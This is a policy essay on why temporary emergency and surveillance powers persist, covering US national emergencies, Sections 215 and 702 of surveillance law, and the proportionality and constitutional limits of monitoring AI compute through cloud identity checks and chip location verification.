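The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to late June 2026. At least 47 were still in force, 37 had ended, and the status of the other seven is unclear from their entries.

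| Period of declaration | Emergencies declared | Still in force in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1999 | 28 | 6 |
| 2000–2018 | 31 | 21 |
| 2019–June 2026 | 32 | At least 20 |

Most of the emergencies from the last century have ended. The more recent ones are lasting longer, even allowing for their age. In mid-2007, when the emergencies in the first group were about as old as those in the second group are now, only eight of the 28 were still in force. Part of the difference is only in how emergencies are counted, since presidents ended several early ones by declaring new ones on the same subject. The rest probably reflects the growth of economic sanctions, which most of these emergencies exist to support.

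The total of 47 is a poor measure of lost liberty, because freezing the assets of a Belarusian official is very different from interning people in Belfast. The list also comes from an unusual system, in which the person who uses the power decides whether to renew it, so it is not evidence of how often sunset clauses work when a legislature has to vote.

Presidents revoked most of these emergencies, and a few lapsed. Congress ended only one, the COVID-19 emergency, through a resolution that President Joe Biden signed in April 2023. The emergency over Hurricane Katrina lasted less than two months, and the one over the 2009 influenza pandemic lapsed after a year. All three concerned events that visibly came to an end. The terrorism emergency of September 2001 concerned a threat with no such end, and Zhang (2026), in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, reports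 that the stated reason for the latest renewal was that "the terrorist threat continues".

Whether an emergency law lasts probably also depends on who bears its burden. COVID-19 restrictions applied to nearly everyone, including legislators and their families. The Special Powers Act was used mostly against nationalists, and Johnson notes that the French measures affected Muslims disproportionately. Most voters could support those laws without being affected themselves. AI oversight would often resemble the terrorism laws in both respects, since the danger has no obvious end and few people would notice the monitoring.

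### Why temporary powers last

Four different causes keep temporary powers going, and a sunset clause deals well with only one of them.

**Routine renewal** is the simplest way for a temporary law to stay in force, because it takes little effort and people come to expect it after a few years. British debates on expiring terrorism powers often lasted no more than an hour and a half. In the United States, the president renews an emergency by publishing a short notice. The Brennan Center found that one emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the previous renewal had been published early, and the White House then renewed it anyway.

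Sunset clauses can make this worse by helping a harsh law pass. Prospect points out that opponents accept a power more readily when they believe it is temporary, and supporters can then work to remove the expiry date.

The remedy is to make renewal harder. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a US bill with bipartisan support, would end any new emergency after 30 days unless both houses of Congress approved it, and they would have to approve it again every year. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, explains that presidents get their emergency powers mainly from Congress, not the Constitution. Congress could therefore attach such conditions by statute, though it would probably need a president's signature. Northern Ireland's parliament also voted on renewal every year, so legislative approval works only where the government might lose the vote.

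**Dependence** is harder to fix, because officials build other arrangements on the temporary power. Congress repeatedly let the statute behind American export controls expire, and presidents declared emergencies to keep the controls in force. The latest emergency, declared in August 2001, is still in effect, although Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018. Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948, and Johnson writes that one reason for extending it is to preserve rules that are valid only during an emergency. Ending either emergency suddenly could do real damage.

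Officials sometimes want emergency powers for a policy they could not otherwise carry out. Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025 and renewed it a year later without further explanation. Diamond describes how agencies have used it to stop coal plants from closing and to scale back environmental reviews, while the administration was blocking wind projects. Diamond works for an organisation that focuses partly on environmental law and is hardly neutral, but blocking new energy supply plainly contradicts the claim of an energy emergency. The emergency over cyberattacks, which presidents have renewed since 2015, supports sanctions and a proposed reporting rule for cloud companies.

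A legislature can limit dependence on an emergency power by requiring the government to prepare from the start for the power to end. For example, it could require a draft of the ordinary law that would replace the power, or a plan to do without it. Israel's Supreme Court asked for something similar when it expected ministers to develop a civilian alternative to phone tracking.

**Fear of blame** affects even politicians who believe a power is no longer useful. On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that France's state of emergency would end within two weeks. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within days, Parliament extended the emergency for six months and restored the search power it had left out of the previous extension. The attack took place during the emergency, which was some evidence that the emergency could not prevent such attacks, but no leader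 could have ended it on those grounds that week.

Ministers have more reason to keep an emergency power than to end it, because ending it too early may leave them answering for deaths, while keeping it too long mostly inconveniences people who have little influence. This pressure could be even stronger for AI, because supporters of monitoring can say that it worked if no catastrophe occurs and that it was too weak if one does. Regular figures on what a power has achieved, like those the French members of parliament collected, give a government evidence to cite when it wants to end the power. The French figures did not persuade parliament in 2016, so an independent reviewer with authority to recommend ending a power might also help, by sharing the blame if something goes wrong.

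The last cause is **transfer into ordinary law**. France's state of emergency and Britain's temporary Act both ended, but officials in both countries kept much of the power these had given them. Someone who only counted expired laws would class both as successes for sunset clauses.

Making an emergency power permanent is sometimes justified, because a danger that lasts for decades needs a settled law, and in both countries the permanent version gave judges a larger role. But the temporary period changed what the legislature compared the new law with. In 2017 French ministers could present searches with a judge's permission as a reduction in emergency powers, though they went further than the law of early 2015 allowed. Before making an AI monitoring power permanent, a legislature should therefore compare it with the law as it stood before the emergency, and ask the government to prove again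 that nothing milder would work.

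## US surveillance powers with expiry dates

Northern Ireland's government could renew the Special Powers Act every year with no risk of losing the vote. The US Congress has been much more divided over two surveillance powers, Section 215 of the Patriot Act and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It let Section 215 expire in 2020 and Section 702 in June 2026, but much of each power remained in effect afterwards.

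### Section 215 and the secret phone records

Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215 let the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) seek orders for "any tangible things" in a terrorism or espionage investigation. The orders came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government. The previous law had covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies. Congress set 16 of the Act's provisions, including Section 215, to expire at the end of 2005.

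Congress missed that deadline and passed two extensions of about five weeks each. In March 2006 it made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent and renewed Section 215 until the end of 2009, adding a requirement that the records be relevant to an authorised investigation. Two months later the court secretly accepted that phone records collected in bulk could meet this requirement. Phone companies then gave the National Security Agency (NSA) daily lists of who had called whom, when and for how long, though not what they said. The government argued that analysts needed the whole collection to find the few terrorist contacts in it. The court renewed its order about every 90 days, but no judge wrote an opinion explaining this reading of the law until 2013.

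Congress extended Section 215 four times while the programme was secret. The last extension, for four years, became law in May 2011, minutes before the deadline. Some members knew about the phone records from classified briefings, but others did not, and nobody could debate them openly. Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had interpreted the law. The public found out in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders.

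In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the government argued before a federal appeals court in New York that Congress had approved bulk collection by renewing Section 215 after the secret court had allowed it. The judges replied that Congress could not have endorsed an interpretation that the public and many members knew nothing about. They also held that records must be relevant to a particular investigation, because otherwise the government could collect anything it might one day want to search. They found the programme unlawful without deciding whether it was unconstitutional, and did not stop it immediately because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks.

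The deadline then forced Congress to decide what to do about Section 215. The provision lapsed at the end of 31 May 2015, and on 2 June Congress revived it in the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection from late November. Phone companies kept the records from then on, and the NSA could request only those connected to a specific number or other identifier.

### What the phone records achieved

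By then the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member federal agency with access to classified files, had examined the bulk programme. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the phone records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Officials had earlier credited surveillance with helping to stop more than 50 plots, but that figure covered surveillance under both Section 215 and Section 702.

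Two of the five members opposed ending the programme. They thought it also helped to quickly rule out a US connection when a plot was discovered abroad. This is a fair point, since a power can be valuable without catching anyone. But bulk collection still failed the necessity test, because investigators could ask the phone companies about a suspect's number without first collecting everyone else's call records.

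The replacement programme was less intrusive but achieved little more. In 2017 the NSA received 534 million call records, including duplicates, under only 40 court orders. The next year it found that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive, and it deleted everything it had collected since 2015. It shut the programme down in early 2019. In February 2020 the Board put the cost at about $100 million over four years. The NSA had produced 15 intelligence reports from the records. Only two gave the FBI information it did not get some other way, and one of those led to an investigation.

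In August 2019, months after the shutdown, the director of national intelligence asked Congress to make the legal authority for the programme permanent in case the programme proved useful later. Because that authority, Section 215, had an expiry date, it could not continue unless Congress renewed it, and Congress agreed only to a short extension. Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020, and an attempt to revive it failed that May after President Donald Trump threatened a veto.

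The FBI went back to the narrower rule that had applied before 2001, except in cases covered by a savings clause, which preserves parts of a law after it ends. The clause lets investigators keep using Section 215 in any investigation that began before the lapse, and for any offence committed before it. The clause has no end date.

### What Section 702 permits

To conduct surveillance under FISA, the government normally has to show a judge probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress enacted in 2008, removed that requirement for foreigners outside the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets and how they will handle and search what they collect. The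 intelligence court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. Agencies then pick the targets themselves and send directives to phone, email and internet companies, which must comply.

There are about 350,000 targets, according to a fact sheet by Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. Agencies select each target, so the collection is narrower than bulk collection. But when a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that person's messages too. The FBI can later search the stored data for a named American without a warrant.

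The main dispute at every renewal is whether those searches should need a warrant. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares them to reading a suspect's tax returns, which the government already lawfully holds. The intelligence court has repeatedly sided with the government on this point. The analogy is weak, though, because people send tax returns to the government on purpose, while someone emailing a cousin abroad does not expect the FBI to read the message. Searching for an American in data that agencies collected to learn about foreigners is also a form of function creep, even if the statute permits it.

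Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012 without major changes, and again in January 2018 and April 2024 with new limits. Since 2024, FBI staff have needed a written justification and the approval of a supervisor or lawyer before searching the collected data for an American, and political appointees may not take part in the approval. According to FBI figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. In congressional testimony, Goitein (2026) warned that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. She also pointed out that the 2024 renewal expanded the power by greatly widening the range of companies the government can compel to help.

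### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Attempts to renew it for five years and for 18 months failed because of Republican defections, so Congress extended it first to 30 April and then by another 45 days. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the second extension passed the House by 261 votes to 111, hours before the deadline.

Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security experience, as temporary director of national intelligence. In the House, 147 Democrats had voted for the 2024 renewal. On 11 June 2026, 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats opposed another short extension, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Section 702 expired the next day.

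Collection continued anyway, because the intelligence court had approved a new certification on 17 March, and under the law any order or directive already in force lasts until its own expiry date. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) adds that companies remain immune from lawsuits if they comply and face fines of at least $250,000 a day if they refuse. Since the court approves procedures rather than individual targets, agencies can presumably keep adding targets.

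Some members of Congress doubted that companies would cooperate. The theory that collection could continue has a close precedent, though Roll Call described it as untested in court. In 2008 Yahoo resisted a directive after Section 702's predecessor had lapsed, and the intelligence court ruled that the directive was still binding. Congress has since made the wording clearer. The government's legal position is strong, although nobody appears to have challenged the current clause.

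Before Section 702 expired, members of both parties warned of grave danger. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reports that after the short extension failed, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned of "a serious calamity on our shores", but the House still left for a week's recess. By mid-July Congress had moved on to other business. The country has not yet had to manage without Section 702, so the lapse provides very little evidence of how it would do so.

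If Congress does nothing before 17 March 2027, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target under the older part of FISA. It may try to avoid that requirement. In June the Republican chairs of two Senate committees asked the administration to prepare an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap.

### Lauenroth's case for expiry dates

Lauenroth (2025) argues in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* that an expiry date changes what happens when Congress fails to act. A permanent power continues, and ending it over the president's veto takes two-thirds of both houses. An expiring power ends unless both houses vote to renew it. The president must therefore persuade them that it is worth keeping, and cannot veto a renewal that adds new limits without losing the whole power.

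Lauenroth's main comparison is with two laws authorising military force, neither of which had an expiry date. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress rejected President George W. Bush's request for broader authority and allowed force only against those responsible and those who had harboured them. Members thought this limit was enough and that they could revisit the law later. Presidents have since cited the 2001 law nearly 40 times, for operations in countries including Niger, Somalia and Yemen. Barack Obama relied on it to fight the Islamic State, which most legal scholars thought it did not cover. Lauenroth concludes that a time limit restrains a president better than a limit on a power's purpose, which officials can reinterpret.

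The second law authorised the Iraq war in 2002. In 2020 the Trump administration cited it to justify killing an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani. Both houses voted to bar unauthorised hostilities against Iran, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House voted 268–161 to repeal the Iraq authorisation in 2021, but the Senate never voted on that bill. Lauenroth points out that if the law had been up for renewal, the same House vote would have ended it. Congress repealed it in December 2025, more than 22 years after the invasion.

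The argument about inaction is convincing, but members might have voted differently if they had not expected a veto. Members who expect one can oppose a power without bearing the consequences, and some would hesitate if their vote would end it.

Lauenroth also says that sunsets produce public debate. Lawfare, a website on national security law, published five articles with "Section 702" in the title in 2018 and 27 in 2023, when the power was about to expire. The government also declassified an unprecedented number of documents that year to make its case. The article count is weak evidence because it covers only one specialist website, and revelations of FBI abuses had also drawn attention to the law. The declassified documents are stronger evidence because the government had little other reason to release so many.

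He acknowledges that leaks and investigations, rather than expiry dates, have usually started these debates. Section 215 is the clearest example. Its deadlines between 2009 and 2011 prompted no public debate about bulk phone records because the public did not know the government was collecting them. The 2015 deadline led to reform because, by then, Snowden had leaked the order and the Board had reported on the results.

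The legal scholar Emily Berman also worries that an expiry date helps a harsh law pass. Lauenroth replies that Congress overreacts after attacks whether or not a law has an expiry date, as the permanent 2001 authorisation shows. This means expiry dates are not the only cause of overreach, but they could still be one.

### Deadline pressure and unrelated demands

Lauenroth treats the risk of deadlock as a normal drawback of majority rule. A more serious problem is that a deadline gives bargaining power to anyone who can block renewal, whatever they want in return.

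In 2026 Johnson and Trump each tied the renewal of Section 702 to a demand unrelated to whether the power was justified. In April Johnson attached a ban on a government digital currency to a three-year renewal, hoping to win over reluctant Republicans. NPR's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reports that the Senate's Republican leader had repeatedly ruled the ban out. The House passed the bill, but it stalled in the Senate. In June Trump said he would not approve a renewal without the SAVE America Act, an election bill with voter identification rules.

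Some bargaining is legitimate. Democrats objected to Pulte partly over personal loyalty to Trump, but the danger of a surveillance power does depend on who controls it. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that Wyden used the April deadline to secure a promise that the government would declassify a court opinion on Section 702 within 15 days. As of 22 June, the Congressional Research Service could find no sign that the opinion had been published. By then Congress had voted on another extension and the power had lapsed.

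Supporters of a power can also attach its renewal to a bill that Congress cannot easily reject. In December 2023, Congress extended Section 702 for four months through the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described the same plan for late 2026. Himes, a Democrat, wanted to act before the new Congress took over in January because, he said, "it's going to be a very different 702" afterwards. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Wyden opposed doing so without major reforms.

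The plan was still unresolved in early December. *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (Common Dreams, 7 December 2026) reported that dozens of House members from both parties had asked their leaders for a separate vote, so that Congress could consider privacy reforms first. They have the better argument, because collection is authorised until March and the new Congress will have more than two months to debate the law. The main reason for hurrying is that the new Congress might decide differently.

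### Designing a sunset clause

An expiry date should cover the statute, the orders officials have issued under it and the data they have stored. In both American cases, only the statute expired.

| | Section 215 after March 2020 | Section 702 after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Lapsed, and a narrower rule returned | Lapsed |
| Existing orders and cases | Power still available for earlier investigations and offences | Certification and directives last until March 2027 |
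| Stored data | Lapse set no deletion date | Database remains searchable |

It is useful to let surveillance continue for a time after the law expires, because a government facing a midnight cutoff could use the prospect of an attack the next morning to force through almost any renewal. The continuing certification helped Congress refuse a bill that most members disliked. But nine months is too long, since it removed the pressure to decide. Sixty or 90 days would be enough to finish urgent work or apply for individual orders. After that, officials should stop searching the stored data and delete it, except for records that a court case or a specific investigation still needs. The law should also forbid officials to continue the same collection under another authority. The risk that they would do so is real, because the NSA had collected phone records in bulk on the president's orders for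 more than four years before it used Section 215.

The government should have to prove that the power is useful, and someone independent should check the proof. Supporters of Section 702 often say that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. That figure shows that officials use the information, but not what would have happened without it or whether the FBI needs to search for Americans without a warrant. For Section 215, the Board more usefully asked what the programme had found that investigators would otherwise have missed. Each part of a power should have to pass that test separately.

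An evaluator also needs protection from the administration it evaluates. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum. A statute could make an independent evaluation a condition of any renewal. An administration that wanted to keep a surveillance power would then have a reason to keep the evaluator working. Congress could repeal that condition, but it would have to do so openly.

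The Board's test is harder to apply to rare catastrophes, because a system for detecting dangerous AI training might run for years without finding any. Norway's health institute had a similar problem when infections were scarce. Officials could provide part of the evidence by staging test cases and publishing how many the system detected, how many innocent customers it flagged, and whether a less intrusive system did as well.

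Before a vote, the public needs to know how the government and the courts interpret the law, how many people it affects (including those who are not targets), and what errors and results it has produced. The government could publish this information without naming targets or revealing technical methods. Section 215 shows that the legal interpretation matters most, because without it even legislators may not know what they are renewing. The government should publish the information at least three months before the expiry date, and the legislature should hold a separate vote that allows amendments. The government has little reason to keep a promise to publish after the vote, like the one Wyden obtained.

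## Monitoring of computing power

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trains a large AI model. The proposal relied on the national emergency over cyberattacks. It never took effect, but it specifies what customer information the government would receive, so it is detailed enough to test for proportionality.

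### The proposed cloud rule

The proposal covers infrastructure as a service, the rental of processing power, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) gives two reasons for the proposal. Hackers rent American servers, use them for theft and espionage, and quickly move to new ones. Foreign actors might also rent enough machines to train AI models that assist or automate cyberattacks.

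To deal with the hackers, cloud companies would collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment before opening an account. They would also log the internet address, date and time of each connection, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. American customers would be exempt, but a company would have to ask every customer to find out who is American. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, would require "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person.

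A second duty concerns AI training. A company would have 15 days to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Besides the customer's details, the report would give:

- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and completion dates
- the type of AI chip and other training practices
- the customer's methods of protecting the trained model, and any serious security incidents in the past four years

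Officials could then ask for more information about any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". This provision is the most worrying because it would let officials go from counting operations to asking what a customer is building without meeting any new standard of evidence. A company that broke the rule could face a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

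The proposed rule contains no compute threshold. Commerce was to publish the technical conditions later, so customers could not tell from the rule whether it applied to them. That alone could make the rule fail the legal-basis step.

Commerce could also have restricted accounts connected with a particular foreign hacker or country. Those restrictions would have lapsed after 365 days unless the secretary of commerce published a finding that they were still necessary. Before restricting a particular foreign person, the secretary would have had to consider whether milder action would be enough. The requirement to submit training reports had no expiry date and no test for milder alternatives, although the reports would mostly have concerned customers who were not suspected of anything.

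### What remains of it

Barack Obama declared the cyberattack emergency on 1 April 2015. Donald Trump ordered the identity checks on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, and Joe Biden added the training reports in his AI order of October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, so the training reports are no longer backed by a presidential order. The identity checks still are, since the March 2026 notice continuing the emergency, published on govinfo, lists the 2021 order among the measures taken under it.

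The Commerce Department appears not to have finalized any part of the proposal. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in FR Tracker's automated record of federal rules, lists no final rule for it.

The emergency would be a poor basis for the training reports even if a president revived them. It concerns foreign cyberattacks, so it could not easily justify monitoring for AI-designed pathogens or for dangerous training by an American company. Congress could authorise reporting for those purposes in an ordinary statute with its own aim and expiry date.

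A different rule has made customers' identity matter more. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop people from renting abroad chips they may not import.

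Under this rule, a customer can lose service because of where its parent company has its headquarters, regardless of what it intends to train. The tuberculosis cases would require evidence about the individual customer. Export controls differ because they are meant to limit what a rival country can do as a whole, and one harmless customer does not defeat that purpose. But that reasoning could not justify restricting domestic customers by category.

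### Finding smuggled chips

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to make sure advanced chips have not reached prohibited countries. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips.

A location signal need not be very precise. A trusted server can send a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer, unless someone has extracted the key. Several servers can narrow down the country without revealing the chip's exact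 address or anything about its work.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this, but it had already announced a monitoring tool for its customers. The tool could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

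In mid-November senators were considering the bill and two others on chip security for the annual defence bill, and negotiators were expected to release a final text in December. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, points out that the "periodic" inspections may give owners time to move smuggled chips before an inspector arrives; random checks would be harder to evade.

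The bill would also allow Commerce to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make these records compulsory, partly because they could later help to verify an international treaty. That argues for function creep before the data exists. If a treaty needs such records, its supporters should justify them when they propose it.

Location checks are a fairly mild way to detect smuggling, and much less intrusive than regular visits to a data centre. Their weakness is that a chip can sit lawfully in Malaysia while somebody in another country uses it over the internet. The November rule is meant to address this through checks on customers, which are more intrusive.

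### Four levels of intrusion

The proposals for monitoring compute fall on a rough scale, from adding up how much compute people use to reading what they compute.

| Level | What officials learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Total usage | How much compute a provider supplies | Privately owned machines |
| Customer identity | Who rents it | False names and purchases split among providers |
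| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Disguised jobs and the model's purpose |
| Code and data | What the customer is building | Abilities that appear only in testing |

Cloud companies already record **total usage** for billing, including the number of chips, the hours they run and the power they consume. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this monitoring as possible now. It is suitable for measuring how much large-scale computing takes place, and it burdens customers very little if providers report totals without names. But officials cannot tell from a total whom to question, and the totals leave out companies that use their own data centres.

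**Customer identity** fills the first of those gaps. Whether identity checks pass the necessity test depends on how many customers a government wants to identify. A rule against hacking has some reason to cover everyone, because a hacker may need only one small server, but that reason does not apply to a rule about large training runs. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. Providers could check the identities of only the customers approaching the threshold and still find large runs just as well.

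The 2024 proposal combined its two aims, as Norway's first tracing app did. The case for identifying every customer is weak, even as a measure against hacking. Some commenters on an earlier version warned Commerce that skilled attackers would evade the checks, for instance with stolen documents or shell companies. Identity checks are easier to defend for large training runs, because someone who spends millions of dollars on compute can hardly expect to remain anonymous to the seller, and an honest customer loses little by proving who they are.

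**Workload classification** uses power consumption, network traffic and similar signals to guess what kind of work the chips are doing. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work. Even at 95% accuracy, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags when covered training runs are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, ten of them training runs covered by the law, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch nine or ten of the covered runs and wrongly flag about 500 other jobs.

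The provider could avoid most of those errors by classifying only jobs above the compute threshold. Classification would then be a reasonable second check, since it could clear a large climate simulation without anyone reading the code. Power data alone cannot do this. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, but other scientific computing also uses a lot of electricity. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake one kind of job for the other.

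Access to a customer's code and data would give officials the best evidence of what the customer intends, but it would also expose trade secrets and often personal information in the training data, such as medical or financial records. Routine access to every customer's data fails the necessity test because officials could first ask the customer for an explanation or have the provider suspend a suspicious job. A warrant for one customer's files could meet the test if it were based on evidence about that customer.

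### Which data the US Constitution protects

American courts would first ask whether monitoring amounts to a search. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches by the government, and a search occurs when officials intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, applies this test to cloud computing and reaches different conclusions for usage records and for the contents of a customer's files.

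The difference comes from the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the phone numbers a person dials. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend it to a phone's location history, because that history reveals so much and people can hardly avoid creating it. Lu thinks that compute purchases and usage logs resemble dialled numbers, because providers need them for ordinary business. She thinks that training data a customer has encrypted is more like the contents of a locked container, so the customer can reasonably expect it to stay private.

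Her distinction is sound, but it does not make usage records harmless. The NSA's bulk phone records contained no conversations either. A two-year log of when and from where a customer connected begins to resemble the location history in *Carpenter*, although courts have so far denied protection to internet addresses. The Fourth Amendment may permit a government to collect such a log without a warrant, but under a proportionality test the government would still have to justify its need for the log.

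The doctrine also offers little protection to many of the people whom the 2024 proposal covered. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from searches by American agents. A foreign customer with data on an American server is in a different position, but may still have a weaker claim than an American.

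### When a provider acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private company that conducts a search for its own reasons. If the company searches on the government's behalf, it counts as a government agent and the Fourth Amendment applies to it. Courts disagree on the test. Some consider whether officials knew of and accepted the search and whether the company meant to help them. Others consider whether the government compelled the search or cooperated with the company, or whether the company performed a public function.

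The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them but does not require them to look for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google had not acted as a government agent when it chose to scan for such images. Lu concludes that the 2024 proposal would not have made cloud companies government agents either, because it required them to report training they knew about but not to search for it.

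Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) explains that "knowledge" in the department's proposal included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from wilful blindness. Commerce also asked the public to suggest "red flags" that would create a presumption of reportable training, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. Because the penalties for a missed report were large, a cautious company might start inspecting its customers' work even though no law required it. A clearer rule would require providers to report only facts they already hold for billing and security.

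If a provider flags a job automatically, officials cannot necessarily open the files. Under the private search doctrine, they may repeat the company's examination but not go beyond it. Federal appeals courts are split on whether an automated match counts as an examination when no employee has looked at the files. If an employee does check them, officials have a stronger basis for opening them, but the provider also looks more like a government agent.

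A company could try to avoid these questions by putting consent to monitoring in its terms of service. Some courts accept that as consent, while others hold that customers keep their rights despite such terms. The second view is better because hardly anyone reads the terms, and if one clause were enough, a few large cloud companies could sign away most of their customers' protection.

### Compelled reports and compelled code

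The First Amendment protects companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. Courts still allow the government to require commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu thinks a report of who trained a model, when, and with how many operations would easily qualify. Providers already collect these facts, so they would not have to search anyone's files or build anything new.

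She is more doubtful about asking a provider whether a model could be used for cyberattacks. The answer is partly opinion, and the provider may not have access to the data needed to form one, so courts might apply a stricter standard. Her objection also makes sense for regulatory design, because a company facing heavy penalties would probably report almost every model as potentially dangerous.

Lu objects mainly to making providers build a way to read encrypted data. She argues that this compels speech, because courts have treated some computer code as expression and because cloud companies publicly promise their customers confidentiality. A law that forced companies to break that promise would have to pass strict scrutiny. It would probably fail, because it would expose every customer's data in order to examine a few, and a malicious customer could still evade it by adding their own encryption.

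The courts have not settled the question. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software that would bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone. Apple challenged the order, but the FBI got into the phone another way before any court gave a final answer. Some scholars argue that encryption software that only performs a function is not protected speech.

The speech argument is the weakest part of Lu's case. Many safety and accounting rules require companies to write software, and a company could turn almost any of them into compelled speech by advertising that it would never comply. But her points about breadth and evasion do not depend on the First Amendment. They show that compulsory decryption fails the necessity test, and probably also the suitability test when applied to the people it is meant to catch.

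### The other side of the encryption debate

The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot by itself create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared it to writing in code or in a foreign language, neither of which the Fourth Amendment had traditionally protected. On this view, officials who lawfully hold an encrypted file do not conduct a new search by decrypting it.

Lu cites critics who reply that a modern encryption key works more like a lock, because an outsider cannot guess it or learn it by studying. She adds that the Supreme Court has treated large stores of digital data differently from paper documents in later decisions. Those are good answers, but Kerr's argument covers only what officials may do with a file they already have. It does not give them a right to take the file or to make a cloud company redesign its service.

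The practical argument for access is stronger. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the cloud provider even while the chips process it. If a customer uses confidential computing to train a dangerous model, a warrant served on the provider may produce nothing useful. Officials could order the customer to hand over the data, but a customer abroad might ignore the order.

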